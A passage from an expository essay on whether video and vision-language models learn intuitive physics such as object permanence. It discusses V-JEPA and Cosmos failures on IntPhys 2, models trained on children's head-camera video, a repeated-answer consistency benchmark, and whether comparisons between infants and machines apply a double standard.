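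But a longer window is not enough by itself. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds, and still scored under 58%. In one simple scene from the debug set, the researchers gave V-JEPA every tenth frame, so that its input included frames from before the ball disappeared. When the ball should have reappeared, its prediction error was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones, so it apparently did not use those earlier frames.

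Cosmos had a more basic problem, which was that its encoder lost the small ball while it was still in plain view. The encoder compresses each frame of the video, and when the researchers turned the compressed frames back into pictures, the ball faded from them. Without that information, the model couldn't predict that the ball would reappear.

The low scores could also come from how surprise is measured. Bordes and colleagues changed how they computed surprise for longer videos, so they also ran the old method on the new benchmark. V-JEPA scored 53.0% with the old method and 53.8% with the new one, which rules out that change as the cause. But the choice of measure can still matter a great deal. On the original IntPhys, Cosmos was at chance when they measured its error in pixels and about 85% correct when they measured it in the model's own encoding. Xu and Cai argue that averaging surprise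 over a whole video can also hide a response to the violation. Still, the measure probably isn't the whole problem, because probes should then have found much clearer information about what is possible than they did.

V-JEPA may also have no general ability. It may have learned only how objects usually behave over a second or two, which would be enough for the original benchmark. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark score alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physics from general skill at modelling movement.

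These explanations predict different results if researchers change one feature of a scene at a time.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory | Keep the scene the same and hide the object for half a second, one, two, four and eight seconds | Accuracy is high for short gaps and falls as they lengthen |
| Low frame rate | Cover the same number of seconds with more frames | Accuracy rises |
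| Unsuitable measure | Measure error only where the object should be, and train a probe on the same videos | These succeed where average surprise fails |
| Poor vision | Make the same change in full view | The model fails even when nothing is hidden |
| Narrow ability | Keep the gap short and hide the object with a screen, a cup, a cloth or a turn of the camera | The model passes with some and fails with others |

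Nobody seems to have run the whole set on one model. On the evidence so far, short memory is probably the largest part of V-JEPA's problem. Still, a model that predicts a hidden ball still exists after one second but not after five has a narrow form of object permanence, whatever the technical reason.

Language models should also be tested on whether they answer from what they are shown or from what usually happens. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. GPT-4o described the dominoes as falling. A smaller model made the same kind of mistake, but it answered correctly when shown a single frame and asked about the gap between the ball and the dominoes. It could detect the gap, so its mistake came from relying on what usually happens.

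Zhao and colleagues built 828 pairs of videos, each with one video that follows expectations and one that defies them. A model passed a pair only if it judged both videos correctly, so random yes-or-no answers would pass 25% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 33% and GPT-4o 31%, and neither passed any of the nine pairs in which something appeared or vanished without cause. Training two open models on 660 of the pairs raised their pass rates on the other 168 from about 13% to 42% and 46%. That improvement supports only the claims about new examples and perhaps new objects, because the test pairs came from the same eight categories as the training pairs. Zhao and colleagues also report gains on IntPhys 2, which would be better evidence of a general improvement.

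### Learning from what infants see

V-JEPA and Cosmos learned from video that adults chose to film or post. If infants generalise better, it might be because what they see is more useful. Two groups have tested this with recordings from cameras on children's heads, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from three children. Each child had worn a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The team compared this model with three others on the main set of IntPhys 2.

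| Model | Training video | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from three children | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for current models to learn intuitive physics. They suggest adding information about a child's own movements, because children might learn by relating what they do to what they then see.

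The results only weakly support that conclusion. All four models scored close to chance, so the test could not have shown whether some training videos were better than others. The V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials was over 70% correct on every rule in the original IntPhys when Garrido's team tested it, so running the children's V-JEPA on that easier benchmark would have been more informative. Xu and Cai tried this with a model of their own, but trained it too briefly to settle the question. Su and colleagues also note that 472 hours is much less than a child sees, and their model is smaller than the others.

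Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the learning method as well as the video. Their model, the Zero-shot World Model, trains on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives the whole of the first frame and a random tenth of the second, and has to fill in the rest:

predicted second frame = prediction from (first frame, 10% of second frame)

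Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted second frame and the real one. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches provided from the second are useful mainly for working out what has moved. One version was trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, aged about five months to five years, and another on 132 hours from a single child.

### Finding objects by asking what moves together

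"Zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples of the task. To find an object in a still picture, Aw and colleagues use the model's predictions in four steps:

1. They take a small patch of, say, a cup and place it slightly to one side in an otherwise blank second frame.
2. The model fills in the rest of the second frame.
3. They measure how far each part of the picture has moved.
4. They count every part that moved along with the patch as the same object.

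If the model has learned that a cup moves as a unit, the handle and rim will move with the patch and the table will stay still. On a set of pictures named after Spelke, which defines objects as separate, bounded things, the version trained on data from all the children did about as well as several programs trained on large numbers of hand-drawn outlines, and slightly worse than the best such program.

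The model learns from moving scenes which surfaces go together, and can then apply this to a still picture. Its use of motion is close to the idea behind the rod-and-box test, in which shared movement leads four-month-olds to see the two ends of a rod as connected. Infants begin to see partly hidden objects as whole some months later when the objects are still than when they move, so in this respect the model's task is more like an older infant's.

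The test does not show that the model completes hidden objects, because a cup's visible parts usually touch. A direct test of this would use a still picture of a rod behind a box. The researcher would move a patch at the top of the rod and measure whether the model also moved the bottom. As a control, the top and bottom could be out of line or differ in colour. A pass would still need a qualification about age, because the youngest children in the recordings were already old enough to pass the moving-rod test.

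Aw and colleagues also built a physics test in which a hand moves one or two objects. It tests whether an object holds together, what happens when someone moves the upper or lower of two stacked objects, and whether a push passes from one object to another or leaves a separate object alone. The version trained on all the children was nearly perfect in almost every category, and the single-child version did about as well. V-JEPA 2 was also nearly perfect after its usual training, but not after training on the children's video.

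The scoring is lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is, so the model only has to do better than predicting no change. The model also receives the hand's new position. The test leaves out object permanence because it uses only two frames, less than half a second apart, and keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight requires memory over many frames.

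| | Su and colleagues | Aw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children's video | 472 hours from three children | 868 hours from 34 children, or 132 from one |
| Main model | V-JEPA | Zero-shot World Model |
| Physics test | Objects hidden for seconds | A hand moving visible objects, over less than half a second |
| Result | Chance | Nearly perfect in most categories |
| Conclusion | Video alone may not be enough for current models | A child's video is enough for many visual abilities, given the right learning method and way of using the predictions |

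The two groups' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that V-JEPA models learn little about physics from children's video. Aw and colleagues show that a different method can learn a good deal from it, which counts against any general claim that such video is too poor to learn from. But they have not shown that the video is enough to learn the abilities that Su and colleagues tested. Aw's team names object permanence and longer memory as the next step. The obvious experiment is to extend their model to many frames and test it on the original IntPhys before trying the harder benchmark.

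Their result also bears on what might be innate. Aw and colleagues describe their position as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learning method and the procedures for using predictions are built in, while knowledge of objects comes from experience. Both built-in parts affected the results. When they used the same trained model with a simpler procedure, or the same procedure with a model trained to fill in both frames equally, performance fell on every task they compared. The procedure for finding objects in effect contains Spelke's principle that objects move as units. The model has to learn which surfaces move together, but the researchers supplied the idea of defining an object that way.

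### Right once and right every time

Even a broad test may give each model only one attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy falls when a model must be right repeatedly. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One, for example, is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which keep the same task but change names, order or layout.

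Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With six correct answers this is 1, and with five it is already down to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family, so one slip in 24 answers reduces it to 33%.

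| Model | Single attempt | All four variants, four times each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from inconsistent answers.

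The pattern of mistakes within families matters most for judging a passed test. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions. A model could therefore answer three versions of a problem correctly every time and get the fourth wrong, although the task was the same. A benchmark with one scene for each principle would often miss this inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and about one failure in six involved something partly hidden or overlapping.

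The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy problems. The results show that a model can pass one version of a question and fail a close variant, but this probably happens less often in ordinary use than in the test.

### Does a wider inference for infants apply a double standard?

Psychologists often conclude from a few looking-time experiments that infants have a general expectation about objects, but few would accept the same conclusion about a network that passed tests using the same scenes.

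For a baby, an unfamiliar stage with a hinged screen is a test with new objects and a new setting. A network's developers may have trained it on similar scenes and tried a dozen model settings before reporting the best result, but nobody has done either with the baby.

We also have more background evidence about infants than about networks. Infants have the same kind of brain as the children and adults they become, who deal with hidden objects all day, so it is reasonable to interpret an early success as the start of an ability that we know will appear. A network has no known course of development like this, and it may pass the test in a way that has no counterpart in people.

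The objection is that this applies a double standard, and some findings from infants support that objection. Infants also fail on new kinds of event. They notice when a tall object disappears behind a short screen months before they notice when one disappears inside a short container. If V-JEPA did this, critics would say it had learned about screens and not about height. Infants' success does not always carry over to another measure either, since two-year-olds who look longer at a wrongly placed ball often cannot find the ball themselves. Infant results are also group averages, with differences too small to show what each baby expects, whereas V-JEPA is right on 98% of individual IntPhys pairs.

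On the original IntPhys, adult online workers did little better than guessing when an object jumped while hidden. On IntPhys 2, the majority of raters were right on 94% to 99% of the continuity videos. Bordes and colleagues blamed the poor first result on the artificial screens, and nobody concluded that adults lack the idea of continuity. Yet when V-JEPA's score fell from the first test to the second, the same researchers inferred a gap in the model's understanding.

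Humanity's First Exam also cannot show whether people are more consistent than the models, because it never tested people on the variants. Four people answered each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers to the final set were correct. At that accuracy, a person whose errors were independent would get all four variants right only about 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each, though people might do better than this.

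The objection is right that the same rules of evidence should apply to infants and machines. Anyone who claims that either will succeed with new events should have to test it on new events. But the same score can justify different conclusions when the other evidence differs. Adults show every day that they expect objects to move continuously, so a poor score from them is a reason to suspect the test. If a robot reliably found and tracked hidden objects in many homes, researchers should be just as ready to suspect a benchmark that it failed.

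This reasoning supports claims about very young infants less well. A four-month-old does almost nothing in everyday life that would confirm an expectation about hidden objects, and developing the ability later does not show that the baby has it now. At this age, a pass with one kind of screen should support a claim only about that kind of screen until other experiments extend it.

IntPhys 2 also cannot show that machines do worse than infants, because its human participants were adults. A five-month-old might do no better than V-JEPA on a ten-second video with a moving camera. The easy scenes with a fixed camera would suit a looking-time experiment, and showing them to infants of several ages would allow a fairer comparison with the models.
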